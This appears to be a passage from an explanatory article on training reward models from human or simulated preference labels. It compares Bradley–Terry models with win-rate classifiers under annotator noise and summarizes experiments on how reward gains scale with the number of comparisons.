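This classifier learns how often a response wins against its typical opponents. For the softmax annotator with rewards 3, 1 and 0, and equally frequent comparisons, the win rates are 92, 43 and 16 percent. The log-odds of these rates preserve the order of the rewards, and the gaps between them, 2.7 and 1.4, happen to be in nearly the same ratio as the true reward gaps, 2 and 1. With a deterministic annotator, A always wins and C always loses, so the classifier's log-odds can grow without limit too.

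To compare the two approaches, Sun and colleagues used existing reward models as annotators on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They added softmax noise, which made 38 percent of the labels wrong at β = 0.5 and 5 percent wrong at β = 10. They trained each new reward model on 40,000 labels, then used it to pick the best of 500 responses to each new prompt.

The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers lost less performance as that share rose. With β fixed at 1, the classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels. The test used only the order of the fitted rewards, so it can't show which method estimated the gaps between them more accurately.

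Error rates in such experiments depend on the responses as well as the annotator. Sun and colleagues calculate that if the rewards of responses to a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation s, a softmax annotator with precision β labels 67.5 percent of random pairs correctly when βs = 1 and 77.8 percent when βs = 2. Doubling the spread of the rewards therefore improves accuracy as much as doubling the annotator's precision.

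One proposal is to increase the spread in quality by having annotators compare responses to different prompts. In experiments with simulated annotators, this produced better reward models than the usual comparisons, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. But the simulated annotators could score any response on a single scale. A person may find it much harder to judge whether a poem answers one request better than a bug fix answers another.

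### Simulated annotators with and without noise

In 2021, Lee and colleagues used B-Pref to test two methods that learn a reward model while training a simulated robot. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the deterministic annotator's labels but often did poorly with labels from the fixed-error annotator or from a softmax annotator with β = 1.

Both methods trained their reward models with the standard Bradley–Terry loss, which matches how the softmax annotator chooses but not how the deterministic annotator does. They still often did worse with the softmax annotator. With a limited number of labels, the harm from wrong answers outweighed any information the noise provided about reward magnitudes.

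On a difficult four-legged robot task, labeling close pairs as equal worked better than using perfect labels alone. An "equal" label counts as half a win for each option, so it pulls the fitted reward gap between them toward zero instead of letting it grow. *RIME* follows the same setup and sets the threshold for "equal" at a tenth of the average reward that the current policy earns over a clip of the same length.

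*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) reports a much larger test. It finds that when a reward model has learned from M comparisons and the policy's KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed K, the improvement the policy can achieve grows roughly in proportion to √(min(log M, K)). This holds for both deterministic and softmax annotators.

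M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels give no information about any others. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of 2M responses has a reward about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. In this model, that is the upper limit even for a developer who knows the exact reward of every response in the data. Cardinal information can therefore bring the policy closer to the limit, but it can't change how fast the limit grows with M.

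Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can achieve growth of this order with noisy labels. Their method compares every pair in a set of responses once and ranks each response by its share of wins, so the noise averages out as the set grows. But the guarantee is weak for realistic datasets. With 300,000 comparisons and noise about as large as the spread of rewards, their bound on the reward lost to noise is far larger than that spread.

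Their experiments are more informative about datasets of this size. The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the true rewards. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and divided them into 300,000 pairs, using each response once. They then created two sets of labels, each with one label per pair. The first set always favored the response with the higher reward, while the second followed the softmax rule, which flipped 33.6 percent of the labels. Finally, they trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons.

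They used the trained reward models for best-of-n sampling and for tilting. Tilting multiplies each response's probability by an exponential function of its fitted reward, as training with a KL penalty would ideally do. They measured the highest true reward reached at each dataset size, and the table shows how much of the variation in these values is explained by the √(log M) curve.

| Reward model | Method | Noiseless labels | Softmax labels |
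|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | Best-of-n | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| 0.6 billion parameters | Tilting | 99.1% | 94.7% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Best-of-n | 98.9% | 96.3% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Tilting | 98.9% | 95.3% |

The curve fits both kinds of labels well, though slightly less tightly with noise. For the smaller model with noisy labels, a plain logarithm fits marginally better. Noise could still have done harm despite the good fit, because two curves of the same shape can have different heights and slopes. Returns also diminish quickly in both cases. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40 percent.

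Tilting worked with noiseless labels even though it depends on the sizes of the fitted gaps. Several features of the training kept those gaps finite, including a single pass through the data, weight decay and limits on the size of each update. The researchers also tried many strengths of tilting and reported the one with the highest true reward. Choosing the strength this way corrects for an arbitrary overall scale in the fitted gaps, but a developer with only preference labels can't do it.
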